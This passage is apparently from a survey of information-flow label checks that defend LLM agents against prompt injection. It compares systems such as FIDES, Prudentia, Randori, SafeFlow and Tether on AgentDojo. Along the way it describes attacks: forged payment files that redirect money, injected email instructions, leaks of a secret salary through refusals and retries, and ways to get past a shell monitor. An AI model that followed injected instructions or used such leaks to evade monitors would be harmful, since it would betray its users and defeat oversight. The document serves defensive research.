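- Untrusted content can influence the agent only through what the system displays and what the verifier decides. If two runs have the same user inputs, the same random choices and the same displays and decisions, the agent behaves identically in both.

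An approval stays valid for later calls and isn't tied to a task, a date, an argument's position or the other arguments in the call. Suppose Ana approves a payment of 480 euros to one supplier in March and 9,000 euros to another in April. In May, the agent may pay 9,000 euros to the March supplier without new approval, because Ana has already approved both the supplier and the amount for the payment tool. The single-use releases in Zhang's Agent libOS avoid this recombination for secret data, but the next message then needs another approval.

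PerMIT can also pool approvals across users. Once enough people have approved a shared memory entry for a tool, others can use it with that tool without a check. Jiang and colleagues argue that this becomes safer as the community grows, under assumptions about how accurate the verifiers are and how many identities an attacker controls. In their tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of dormant attacks on memory, no attack succeeded when the agent or a lightweight model acted as verifier. Communities of up to 90 agents didn't promote any of the directly injected entries. The theorems assume that each approval is correct, so if a verifier approves the stranger's account number, that endorsement is permanent.

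### A release that an explanation cannot authorise

When several agents share a task, steps that each look harmless can combine into a harmful release. One agent reads a configuration file, another extracts an access token from it, and a third sends an email. *SafeFlow*, by Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), tracks labels through the whole chain and delays irreversible actions until it has checked the complete workflow.

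The rules always block some combinations, such as protected data flowing into an external email. Other irreversible actions go ahead only if the assigned task needs them and their target is authorised. A model may point to evidence for either condition, but its explanation can't remove a label. So an injected instruction can't get a protected token released by having an agent describe the email as routine maintenance.

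Models still influence the outcome before the fixed rules apply. They assign the initial labels, plan the subtasks and reconstruct the context of each step, and the rules rely on those records. If a model fails to mark the configuration file as sensitive, the rules may not block anything.

The results are consistent with firm rules applied to fallible labels. Across four benchmarks, Dai and colleagues' SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. When they wrapped the requests in known jailbreaks, between 19.1% and 32.3% succeeded. Agents using SafeFlow completed 89% to 92% of harmless tasks, compared with 94% to 97% without it. SafeFlow did better than the other defences in the comparison, but it stops most attacks rather than all of them, so a determined attacker could keep trying.

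### If the planner can endorse

Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMBDA, lets the planner put `endorse` in its own code. This is open to the same objection as letting a model use `trust` freely, because the planner can undo the protection whenever the labels block an action.

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs. That rate somewhat overstates the protection the labels give, because in about two thirds of the pairs of user task and attacker task, the attack needed a step that the planner's code would never contain. Both successes were among the 423 runs of the remaining pairs, and both involved the same pair. The user asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with another payment request. The planner's code endorsed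 the details from the file, and the money went to the attacker.

Without `endorse`, the attack fails, but the agent also can't pay a genuine bill from a file. In runs without attacks, removing `endorse` reduced the number completed from 36 to 30 out of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

Garby and colleagues accept that nothing in the language stops an overly permissive planner, but they argue that the damage is limited. Endorsement can't leak secrets, by the theorem above. The planner writes its endorsements before it sees any untrusted data, so an attacker can't use that data to make it add one. The surrounding software can also restrict which endorsements take effect.

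One such restriction limits chains of endorsements. Suppose a program endorses some text from an email and then sends it to a model that writes more code. The conversation still counts as trusted, so the new code runs under a trusted pc and its own endorsements have full effect. The email text could gain more trust than the first endorsement was meant to give it. Garby and colleagues' `robust_endorse` permanently marks each value it endorses. Anything computed from that value inherits the mark, and trying to endorse a marked value stops the program. The software must also reject generated code that uses the plain `endorse`. Garby and colleagues haven't yet found a formal definition of what this guarantees.

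The reply is convincing for secrets but much less so for payments. A payment to the wrong account is an integrity failure, so a theorem about secrecy doesn't help. Writing the plan early stops the stranger from choosing which values the planner endorses, but if the planner endorses whatever account the file names, the file's author still chooses the account. `robust_endorse` would let both successful attacks through, since Randori endorses each value only once. `bounded_endorse` would stop them, but it would also block every genuine bill from a supplier who isn't on the list. A real bill and a forged one have the same labels, so someone who knows the supplier has to tell them apart.

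## Which tasks an agent can still do under label checks

An agent that checks labels can't pay an unfamiliar supplier's bill without help, but it can forward the bill to a colleague and, if suitably designed, summarise it. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft precisely defined the differences between these tasks and used the definitions to design their agent, FIDES.

### What it means to do a task

In their model, a task t consists of the user's request, a list of tools, and a set D of situations the agent might face, such as all the inboxes Ana could have this morning. The meaning of the task is a function

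⟦t⟧ : D → sets of action sequences

For each situation d, it gives every sequence of tool calls, ending in an answer, that would satisfy the request. Queries to the model don't count as actions, because Ana doesn't care how often the assistant makes them.

A task is data-independent if a single sequence works in every situation:

⋂_{d ∈ D} ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅

A task is data-dependent if the tool calls it requires depend on the data the agent reads, and data-independent otherwise. "Do the tasks on my to-do list" is data-dependent because two lists can require different tool calls. "Send my three latest emails to Carla" is data-independent if a tool call may refer to an earlier result by name, because the agent can then fetch three emails and send the results with the same calls for any inbox.

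Costa and colleagues use "planner" for the software around the model, which decides what the model sees and what happens to its replies. A planner realises a task with a given model if, for every d in D, the sequence it produces lies in ⟦t⟧(d). When they compare designs, they sometimes ask only whether there is some model with which the planner realises the task. This separates tasks that a design rules out from tasks that a particular model gets wrong, a distinction that benchmark scores don't make.

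### Three tasks and four planners

Take a simple policy: a tool call is safe if the model chose it when everything in its context was trusted. The arguments may still be untrusted. Assume that all email text has label U, and that Ana makes three requests:

- Forward: send my three latest emails to Carla.
- Summarise: send Carla a summary of my three latest emails.
- Meeting: if one of my three latest emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar.

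| Task | Basic planner | Hides results in variables | Adds a quarantined model | May also see a yes/no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Blocked | Works | Works | Works |
| Summarise | Blocked | Stuck | Works | Works |
| Meeting | Blocked if there is a request | Stuck | Stuck | Works under a looser policy |

The basic planner puts the emails into the model's context. Every later call has label U, so the policy blocks even forwarding the emails, which doesn't require reading them. The planner completes the third task only when there is no meeting to schedule.

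The second planner stores the emails in `$VAR1` and shows the model only that name. The model can forward them by requesting `send_message(Carla, $VAR1)`, since only Ana's request influenced that choice. To summarize them, though, the model has to open the variable, which gives its context label U, as before.

A quarantined model solves this by reading `$VAR1` and writing a summary into `$VAR2`, which the main model sends without reading. The stranger can still corrupt the summary but can't change who receives it. The agent still can't do the meeting task. The quarantined model can detect whether there is a request, but its answer also goes into a variable that the main model doesn't read, so the main model can't decide whether to create an event.

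The fourth planner reveals just that answer:

1. Fetch the emails into `$VAR1`.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether `$VAR1` contains a meeting request, and store the answer in `$VAR2`. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing anything outside a given format, forces the answer to be true or false.
3. Open `$VAR2`. The main model learns one bit.
4. If the answer is true, have the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into `$VAR3`.
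5. Create the event from `$VAR3`.

Strictly speaking, step 5 breaks the policy because the context now contains one untrusted bit. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the policy in this case, since a single true or false is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. That is reasonable for a calendar, but for payments it would allow Trigger again, the program in which an email determines whether Ana pays a genuine supplier.

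### Output types as part of the label

FIDES can make that distinction because its labels also record how much information a value can carry. Output types form a lattice of their own:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

Here enum is a choice from a fixed list. A full label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual security label and μ is a type. These pairs form a product lattice, as the pairs of writers and readers do.

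The answer in `$VAR2` has the label (untrusted-public, bool). A calendar tool could accept untrusted data up to bool, while a payment tool could accept none. Unlike with endorsement, the value stays marked as untrusted, and each tool has its own limit on untrusted influence.

The join of bool and bool is bool, so a context with ten revealed boolean answers would still count as bool, even though it carries ten bits. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether an admitted value was a harmless exception or a real leak.

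FIDES hides a result in a variable only if the result's label would raise the label of the context, and it decides this field by field. The model can therefore see an email's verified sender and date, with variable names in place of the subject and body.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. AgentDojo has no labels, so they treated a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. One attack in one email's body therefore made every email body untrusted. Payments and password changes required a trusted context, but the agent could send a message from an untrusted context if every recipient was allowed to read the data and the message contained no untrusted link.

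They also sorted the tasks by hand.

| Environment | Data-independent | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

The version they tested left out constrained answers, which they considered unnecessary for most of these tasks. With a perfect model, it should therefore complete every task in the first two classes, or about 79% of all tasks. The next table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o and o1 when there were no attacks.

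| Environment | Basic, policies off | Basic, policies on | FIDES, policies off | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% / 70.0% | 37.0% / 48.0% | 63.5% / 77.5% | 59.0% / 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% / 82.0% | 73.0% / 75.0% | 50.0% / 75.0% | 41.0% / 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% / 96.2% | 37.5% / 37.5% | 65.0% / 78.8% | 52.5% / 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% / 87.6% | 20.0% / 17.1% | 63.8% / 79.0% | 47.6% / 54.3% |

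With policies on, FIDES beats the basic planner by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. Travel tasks are the exception. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding data helps little and makes the tasks harder for the model.

In banking, FIDES with o1 completed 56.2% of tasks, exactly the share that are data-independent, and in Slack it completed 54.3%, close to the data-independent share of 57.1%. Its design seems to have limited it in both. In workspace and travel, where 95% and 90% of tasks are data-independent, FIDES fell more than 20 points short of those shares, which suggests that the model was the limit.

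The match in banking is partly luck, though, because agents sometimes completed tasks that should have been impossible. One task was to change the password if there was a suspicious transaction. Amounts and dates were trusted, so the model saw a large amount, called it suspicious and changed the password without opening the untrusted description. In another case, a planner that couldn't read transaction descriptions guessed that the only payment on 1 January was the New Year's gift.

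Costa and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4o failures by hand and found that most were intended, such as refusing to follow payment instructions in a file. Others were avoidable mistakes. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the model still requested a list of all channels, which made its context untrusted.

With GPT-4o, no injections succeeded against either planner when policies were on. Without policies, 152 succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, which could still open a variable and follow injected instructions in it.

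### How much of the security comes from planning first

Garby and colleagues report newer results for the banking environment, comparing Randori with their own reruns of CaMeL. Each agent completed 48 runs without attacks, three for each of the 16 tasks.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, with `endorse` | 36 | 31 |
| Randori, without `endorse` | not reported | 26 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | 34 |
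| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | 18 |

On GPT-5.2, Randori completed twice as many runs as CaMeL with policies. Endorsement does not seem to explain all of this difference, because on MiMo-v2.5 Randori completed 26 runs without endorsement and CaMeL completed 18. Randori enforces a subset of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of the difference. The 95% intervals are also wide, at about 19 to 27 percentage points in each direction, because there were only 16 distinct tasks.

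A model often needs several tries to write a working program, but an error message can contain untrusted data, which gives the next program label U before it starts. CaMeL avoids this by keeping its retry loop outside the label tracking, which opens the leak described earlier. Randori instead runs the program on an invented bank account, where all data counts as trusted, until it works, and then runs it once on the real account. This rehearsal doesn't reveal label errors, so the model gets no chance to correct them.

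Garby and colleagues also asked which attacks the labels actually had to stop. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needs a step that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. If Ana asks for a summary of recent transactions, the program has no payment in it, and if the model wrote the program before reading anything, no transaction description can add one. Only in the other 47 pairs does the program already contain the kind of step the attacker needs, so only those pairs test the labels. (ELBA and TACIT get no head start from planning first, because their models write code after seeing results.)

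Planning first doesn't guarantee security either. In two of the CaMeL runs without policies, an attack succeeded on one of the 97 pairs where attacks were expected to fail. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the model had written a small interpreter with a branch for every tool, so text in the file could determine which tool was called.

The benefit of label checks depends on how often an attacker manages to take over the model. In CaMeL's reruns without policies, attacks succeeded in only 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. With policies on, none succeeded, but the agent lost 14 to 16 of its 48 successful or potentially successful runs. Label checks added little security here relative to the tasks lost, but AgentDojo's standard attacks are weak against recent models. Far more attacks succeeded when Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker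 full control of a subagent.

### Asking a person instead of failing

A blocked call doesn't have to end the task, because the agent can ask the user for approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label checks because they gave the protected agent no human help, while the unprotected agent acted as if a person had approved everything. Real products do ask for approval; GitHub Copilot Chat in the editor Visual Studio Code, for example, requests it for every tool call that does more than read.

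Their measures count the calls that the policy would refuse, where a person has to step in. Let v(τ) be the number of such calls in a run τ.

- TCR@k, the task completion rate at k, is the share of tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k.
- HITL load (for "human in the loop") is the sum of v(τ) over all successful tasks.

TCR@0 measures what the agent can do alone, and TCR@∞ what it can do with unlimited approvals.

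The agent Prudentia adds three things to FIDES. The model can see in each tool's description which policy applies. Before opening a variable, the model must write down why it needs the contents and which calls it will make next. It can also ask the user to endorse a variable's contents instead of approving each later call. If Ana's ten-item to-do list arrives by email, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. The model can open the variable without asking if nothing consequential follows, such as when the agent only shows her the text.

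These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5. The basic agent without labels has to ask before every consequential call.

| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no labels | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The first two agents behave identically, so the drop from 52.0 to 40.4 approvals comes entirely from using labels to decide when to ask. Under the same policies, Prudentia needs less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES.

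Prudentia needs a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks alone than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%) and needed more approvals (23.8 against 7.8). HITL load also makes agents that fail look better than they are, because it leaves out unsuccessful tasks. Prudentia with GPT-4o cost roughly 4 to 10 times as much per task as the basic agent with labels, though the average was never much above 6 cents.

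On WASP, a benchmark of 84 cases in which an agent uses simulated GitLab and Reddit websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack diverted it. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. But the user only asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post. Both tasks are data-independent, so WASP is the easiest case for a planner that hides untrusted text.

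No people took part in these tests, so Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the calls in a successful run and stop an attack. Real users who see many prompts start approving them without reading. Fewer prompts should help, but each endorsement then covers more. If a stranger adds an eleventh item to Ana's to-do list, a single approval releases that item with the rest, whereas call-by-call approval would have shown it separately. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompts to future work.

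### Labels that outlast the request

The tests so far start each task with an empty memory. Suppose Ana asks on Monday for the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". An agent that keeps one long conversation still has Monday's untrusted text in its context, so on Tuesday the policy blocks the payment and everything else that needs a trusted context. This label creep is severe because the agent becomes less useful every day until somebody clears its memory.

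*SPA* avoids this by storing every result separately with its label. When Ana makes a new request, the planner receives only a description of each stored item: its format, what it represents, why an earlier plan produced it and which request it came from. The planner's context therefore stays trusted. The label U returns only when a plan retrieves the stored value, and then affects only the steps that depend on that value. Tuesday's payment to the account in the invoice still fails, but Ana's other requests are unaffected.

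To test this, *SPA* splits each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests, so that later requests need the results of earlier ones. The planner is GPT-5.4-nano, a small model.

| Measure | Single request, checks off | Single request, checks on | Several requests, checks off | Several requests, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attacks | 53.0% | 29.0% | 62.5% | 35.3% |
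| Attacks succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored values from the planner did little harm. When a request needed an item that an earlier one had saved, the planner retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Showing the planner the stored values raised completion only from 62.5% to 65.9%. The label checks did more harm, rejecting about 53% of runs in the single-request version and 45% in the other.

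*SPA* loses some tasks because of design choices that other systems don't make. It gives each tool one trust requirement for all its arguments. If a messaging tool requires a trusted recipient, it must also refuse an untrusted message body, so it couldn't even forward an email. *SPA* also rejects a whole plan if one step is forbidden, and it doesn't let the model try again. The ban on retries is deliberate, because a model that could see the reasons for rejection might revise an unsafe plan until it passed. To recover some of the lost tasks, *SPA* suggests a separate label for each field, a separate requirement for each argument and limited endorsement.

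Labels also spread between agents that work together. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this without any language model. Each agent keeps the most restrictive label it has encountered. A task is a random dependency graph of tool calls, some of which introduce a sensitive label. The paper measures loss as the share of calls that introduce the sensitive label or run under it.

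The layout of the agents affected how many calls were lost. If all messages pass through a central coordinator, the coordinator picks up the sensitive label and passes it on to agents that never needed the sensitive data. With five working agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, this layout lost about 5 percentage points more calls than an ideal one in which data goes only to the agents that need it, while a hierarchy lost about 4 points more than the ideal and a ring about 3. Direct links between all agents did as well as the ideal layout, but the number of links to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also reduced the losses.

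Even the ideal layout lost calls, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents will also need declassification. Their measure probably overstates the loss, because it counts every call under a sensitive label as lost when a real policy would allow many of them.

### Unsafe tasks or coarse labels

Two explanations are common for the tasks that agents can no longer complete. Garby and colleagues quote Zhou and colleagues as observing that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". On this view, those tasks are unsafe and a good defence should refuse them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes more of the losses to the restrictions. Agents may have good reasons to follow outside documentation or release selected secrets, and nobody has settled which parts of a model's context should have separate labels.

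The Slack tasks fit the first explanation fairly well. Costa and colleagues classified 9 of the 21 as data-dependent, which leaves 12, and ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks with its policies on. The banking tasks in which the agent must pay whatever a file specifies also fit this explanation, but only if the file is untrusted. Costa and colleagues labeled fields as untrusted because the benchmark's attacks used them. If only Ana can edit the file, its correct label is T, and the same payment breaks no rule.

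Other losses come from coarse labels. In one workspace task, the agent must return a password reset link from a recent email. The inbox contains a message from the service's own domain and another from a lookalike address at a free email provider. FIDES failed to return the right link because it didn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Labels based on verified senders would have distinguished the two messages.

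*Sightline* (2026) applies a trained classifier to a model's attention to judge which inputs influenced an output, and drops the labels of the rest. On 120 replayed AgentDojo steps from a small model under attack, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels. Its miss rate, the share of real influences whose labels it dropped, was 3.9%. With the remaining labels, an integrity policy like that of FIDES still blocked all 34 attack calls.

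Zero failures in 34 is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. The miss rate also holds only if new runs resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker has an incentive to make them differ. The test counted labels rather than completed tasks, so it is unclear how many tasks the method would recover.

Both explanations leave out the planner's skill, which seems to matter more than either, at least for AgentDojo. Prudentia and FIDES ran with the same model and policies. FIDES completed 21.8 percentage points fewer tasks without approvals than with unlimited approvals, while for Prudentia the gap was 7.3 points. Most of the tasks that FIDES completed only with approvals were therefore neither unsafe nor ruled out by coarse labels, since a planner that accounted for the rules found a permitted way to do them.

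Nearly all of Prudentia's remaining tasks needed only one approval. Better labels could remove the need for some of these approvals, for instance when text labeled untrusted actually came from Ben.

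## The assumptions behind the guarantees

Prudentia's small number of approval requests is reassuring only if the labels behind them are right and the checks cover everything the agent does. The security argument for label checks has this outline:

1. Every piece of data that the agent reads has a correct label.
2. The software tracks every path by which that data can influence an action.
3. The property that somebody proved about the software is the one the user needs.
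4. The trusted base works correctly. This is the set of components that the guarantee depends on, such as the compiler, the tool library and the policy engine.
5. The policy forbids what the user would want it to forbid.

Therefore, untrusted data cannot cause a forbidden action.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt has to be about one of the five.

### Premise 1: sources have correct labels

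Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tool servers. Microsoft and GitHub extended GitHub's MCP server so it can label its results. It labels content from public repositories untrusted-public and content from private repositories trusted-secret. This rule is sensible, but it can mislabel content. If Ben pastes a supplier's message into an issue in the firm's private repository, the server labels the supplier's words trusted-secret, and every later check accepts them.

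The label format allows each field of a result to have its own label, and a field without one takes the label of the part that contains it. But GitHub's server labels only the result as a whole, so an issue's author and its text get the same label. Finer labels require separate work for each tool. Microsoft's gateway for other servers needs a description of each tool's output, a Python function that computes the labels, and a policy. Even in their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues labeled fields only one level deep, so a record inside another record got a single label.

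A firm with hundreds of unlabeled tools could treat all their results as untrusted and secret, which is safe but blocks a lot of work. Microsoft suggests guessing the labels from the hints that servers already publish about their tools. For example, results from a tool that reaches the open internet would be untrusted. But a compromised server can change its hints. For that reason, *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) assigns tool descriptions even less trust than untrusted tool results.

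Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, let a label stay unknown until a check needs it. They borrow the idea from gradual typing, in which programmers add types to an existing program a little at a time. APPA's label for a piece of data is a pair (L, S), where L is the join of all the known labels and S is the set of sources whose labels are missing. Combining two pieces of data gives

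(L₁ ⊔ L₂, S₁ ∪ S₂).

"Unknown" means that a label is missing, and it is not a level between T and U. Unlabeled data can pass through intermediate steps, and APPA looks for the label only when a tool's policy depends on it. It then runs a cast, a registered piece of code that examines the source and returns a label. Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may return. If no cast applies, the check fails.

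Suppose Ana's assistant starts using an unlabeled supplier portal. The assistant can read and compare records, but it needs a cast to pay an account from the portal. One cast might use a classifier to check whether the record looks genuine. If that cast's ceiling is U, it can never make the payment possible, even if a forgery fools the classifier. Another cast might compare the account with the firm's ledger, and Ana could reasonably allow that one to return T.

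Kravchenko and colleagues proved that casts can't make L more permissive or return labels beyond their ceilings. They also proved that any check that passes with partial labels would pass with complete ones, provided that no cast returns a label more permissive than the correct one. That condition is premise 1 applied to much less code, because a firm needs correct labels only where a sensitive tool depends on them. No attack succeeded in APPA's 1,320 guarded test runs, but APPA assumes that tools' declared labels are accurate, so the runs are little evidence about what happens when those labels are wrong.

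### Premise 2: the software tracks every path

A compiler checks the program it receives, but that program may launch another one. If a TACIT user allows the agent to run Python, for example, the compiler checks the Scala code that starts a script, but nothing checks what the script does with the files it opens.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths from an agent's decision to an effect and works out which ones a check can cover from each of several positions. A gateway in front of the tool servers covers only the calls that pass through it. A check inside the agent's own software covers a command when the agent launches it, but not what a background process does after the call has returned. By this analysis, no check outside the operating system's kernel can cover five of the 15 paths. A kernel monitor can observe nearly everything, but its record omits message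 contents and includes activity from unrelated processes. The paper's test workload used only four of the 15 paths, which leaves much of the analysis untested.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, address the problem for agents that run shell commands. Their monitor, Tether, doesn't try to predict a command's effects from its text:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and records the command's requests to the operating system.
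2. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates the record into abstract actions, such as `copy(a, b)` or `upload(a, host)`.
4. A policy engine checks these actions against the labels of the files and of the agent's context. If the policy allows them, the file changes and network requests take effect. Otherwise, Tether discards them.

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless file called `report.txt`, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies a sensitive inventory into `report.txt`. Tether allows this too, but the file's label rises. When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether refuses it.

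Tether can't observe what happens inside a process, so it assumes that everything the process has read flows into everything it writes afterwards. This avoids missed flows but causes false alarms. For instance, a text search across the whole disk opens secret files, and Tether then treats the agent as if it had read them.

On two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering, Tether stopped all 344 attacks whose actions it could trace, and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second model reviews proposed commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts. These figures probably overstate Tether's performance, because its designers refined the policy on traces from the benchmarks and left out attacks that used background processes or databases, which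 Tether can block but can't yet track data through.

A path can also be hidden inside a single tool. One of APPA's test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one call. A monitor that checks only the agent's current label would allow the call, because that label is not yet confidential. APPA first joins the agent's label with the label of the data the tool has declared it will read, so it refuses the call before the tool reads anything.

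Information can also leak through the software around a checked interpreter. CaMeL's retry loop is untracked and leaks one bit per attempt. Suppose Ben's salary is a whole number of euros below 131,072 (2¹⁷). A program that triggers a refusal only when the salary is above a chosen threshold can halve the range of possible salaries on each attempt, so 17 attempts reveal the salary exactly. CaMeL censors the error messages that pass between attempts, but Garby and colleagues point out that this gives no formal guarantee. A limit of k attempts would cap this leak at k bits, and putting the loop inside the tracked language, as Randori does, brings it under the theorem.

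### Premise 3: the proved property is the one the user needs

FIDES comes with a proof of explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Let d be all the data that the tools can read and write, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two versions agree on everything public. A run from d₁ takes some sequence of steps. Let g be the function that those steps apply to the data. A program satisfies explicit secrecy if

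g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) whenever d₂ ≈ d₁.

Noninterference instead compares the results of two actual runs, one from d₁ and one from d₂. The two definitions differ when a secret decides which steps the program takes:

```
if salary(payroll, "Ben") > 55000
  then post("yes") else post("no")
```

Suppose Ben earns 52,000 euros in d₁ and 58,000 in d₂. The run from d₁ posts "no", so g is the function that adds "no" to a public channel. Applying g to d₂ also adds "no", and the same argument works for "yes", so the program satisfies explicit secrecy. But the actual run from d₂ posts "yes", so noninterference fails. A program that posts the salary itself fails both definitions, because g then copies a number that differs between d₁ and d₂. Trigger is the counterpart for integrity, since the email determines whether a payment happens but supplies no part of it.

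FIDES's policy checks might still refuse the salary program, because a message the model writes after reading a salary has the salary's label, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. Costa and colleagues deliberately chose explicit secrecy, the weaker property. They argue that noninterference would in effect forbid every tool that may write public data once the agent has called a tool that may read secrets, and that explicit secrecy is enough to stop most practical injections. Garby and colleagues reply that explicit secrecy is weakest where programs can easily turn data into decisions. Language models can easily do this. A hijacked model could encode an account number in its choice of harmless-looking calls, one call for each digit.

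Tether has a similar limit. It judges one run at a time, so it can't guarantee noninterference either.

None of these systems' guarantees covers timing. If a calculation takes longer for higher salaries, the arrival time of the next public message reveals something about the salary. Even the LLMBDA theorem does not rule out this leak, or leaks through whether a program hangs or stops.

A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose a stranger's email persuades Ana's assistant to try to open Ben's disciplinary record, and the monitor replies that disciplinary records are restricted. If the reply for someone without a record would have been "no such record", the assistant can infer that Ben has one. It can then mention this in its next email, and the labels won't block the email because the assistant never read any secret data. Chinaei calls this pattern causality laundering.

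Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor, keeps a graph of tool calls and their results. It adds a node for each refused call, links that node to the next call, and refuses any call that such a link leads to. In a scripted test, it blocked an email announcing that a protected file existed, while a simpler provenance check let the email through. But the monitor had refused to open the file because its path matched a fixed list, and it would have done so whether or not the file existed, so the email contained a guess rather than a leaked fact.

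The rule is also very strict. Taken literally, it refuses any call that comes right after a refusal, so one blocked request could stop the agent for the rest of the session. Chinaei accepts that false alarms will occur and suggests adjustable time windows.

A milder treatment is to use ordinary labels. The monitor can treat its refusal message as data and give it the label of whatever determined the answer. A refusal based on a public list of paths is then public, while one that depends on whether Ben has a record is secret and can't influence an email to a stranger. Even more simply, the monitor can give the same answer whether or not Ben has a record.

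### Premise 4: the trusted base works correctly

Every guarantee depends on code that nobody has proved correct, but the amount and kind of code differ.

| System | What the proofs cover | What has to work without a proof |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT and ELBA | Parts of the design, but no machine-checked theorem about the whole agent system | The Scala or Haskell compiler, the trusted library code and the run-time checks |
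| LLMBDA | Noninterference for the language, and the interpreter's agreement with its definition | Lean itself, the code that calls the model, the source labels and the tools' checks |
| Tether | How the policy engine combines rules, and seven properties of one policy | Lean itself, the operating system, the tracing software, the network proxy and the translation into abstract actions |

The argument for trusting an established compiler is that many programmers have used it for years and reported its bugs. A new interpreter has no such history. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a string, so a program could make the stranger's account number trusted just by formatting it. The argument from long use is weaker for TACIT, however, because TACIT relies on Scala's capture checking, which is still experimental.

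LLMBDA has the strongest proof of the three, since its theorems are about the same Lean program that runs the agent. Unproved code makes the network call to the language model, but the larger gap is in the tools. LLMBDA assumes that all data sources are inside the program, and Randori's bank account is simulated there. Connecting the agent to a real bank would add code that the theorems don't describe.

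Tether's proofs show that a more permissive rule can't override a refusal, that the order of rules doesn't matter, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. These proofs cover only abstract actions. If the tracing software misses a copy, the engine applies the rules correctly to an inaccurate record.

Sistla and colleagues therefore tested the tracing in two ways. They generated random sequences of file operations, ran each sequence as a shell script using randomly chosen mechanisms, and compared Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also asked a model to break the system on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as they fixed gaps, such as untracked hard links, which give one file a second name. An early version was easy to get around even though it had the same kind of proved engine. Their best argument for the approach is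 that each successful attack exposed a specific bug they could fix, whereas a change to a model's prompt may not stop the next similar attack.

### Premise 5: the policy expresses what the user meant

Suppose Ana types "pay the bill in `bill.txt`", and somebody has replaced the account number in the file. If the assistant pays the new account, it has done what she asked. She wanted it to pay what the firm owes its supplier, but neither the request nor the labels contain that information.

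The genuine and altered files both have the label U, so a label policy must allow both payments or refuse both. The policy could distinguish them only if the alteration changed the label, for example because the storage system records every editor and the forger is a new one.

Garby and colleagues note that four systems were left with the same few attacks on AgentDojo. These are two kinds of result, and only one involves money going to an attacker.

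| System | Paid as an altered document instructed | Counted as attacked because of the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | Yes, in two runs of the same case | None reported |
| CaMeL | Yes, in one case | One, for quoting hotel reviews |
| TACIT | None reported | One, for quoting hotel reviews |
| FIDES | No, it refused payments that a file dictated | Several, including calls that it had blocked |

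The CaMeL entries follow Garby and colleagues' account. CaMeL's designers consider the payment case outside their threat model. The hotel cases are false alarms if the agent only quotes a review the user asked for, but less clearly so if it presents a stranger's recommendation as its own. Costa and colleagues don't protect against that, though the text keeps its untrusted label, which an application could show to the user.

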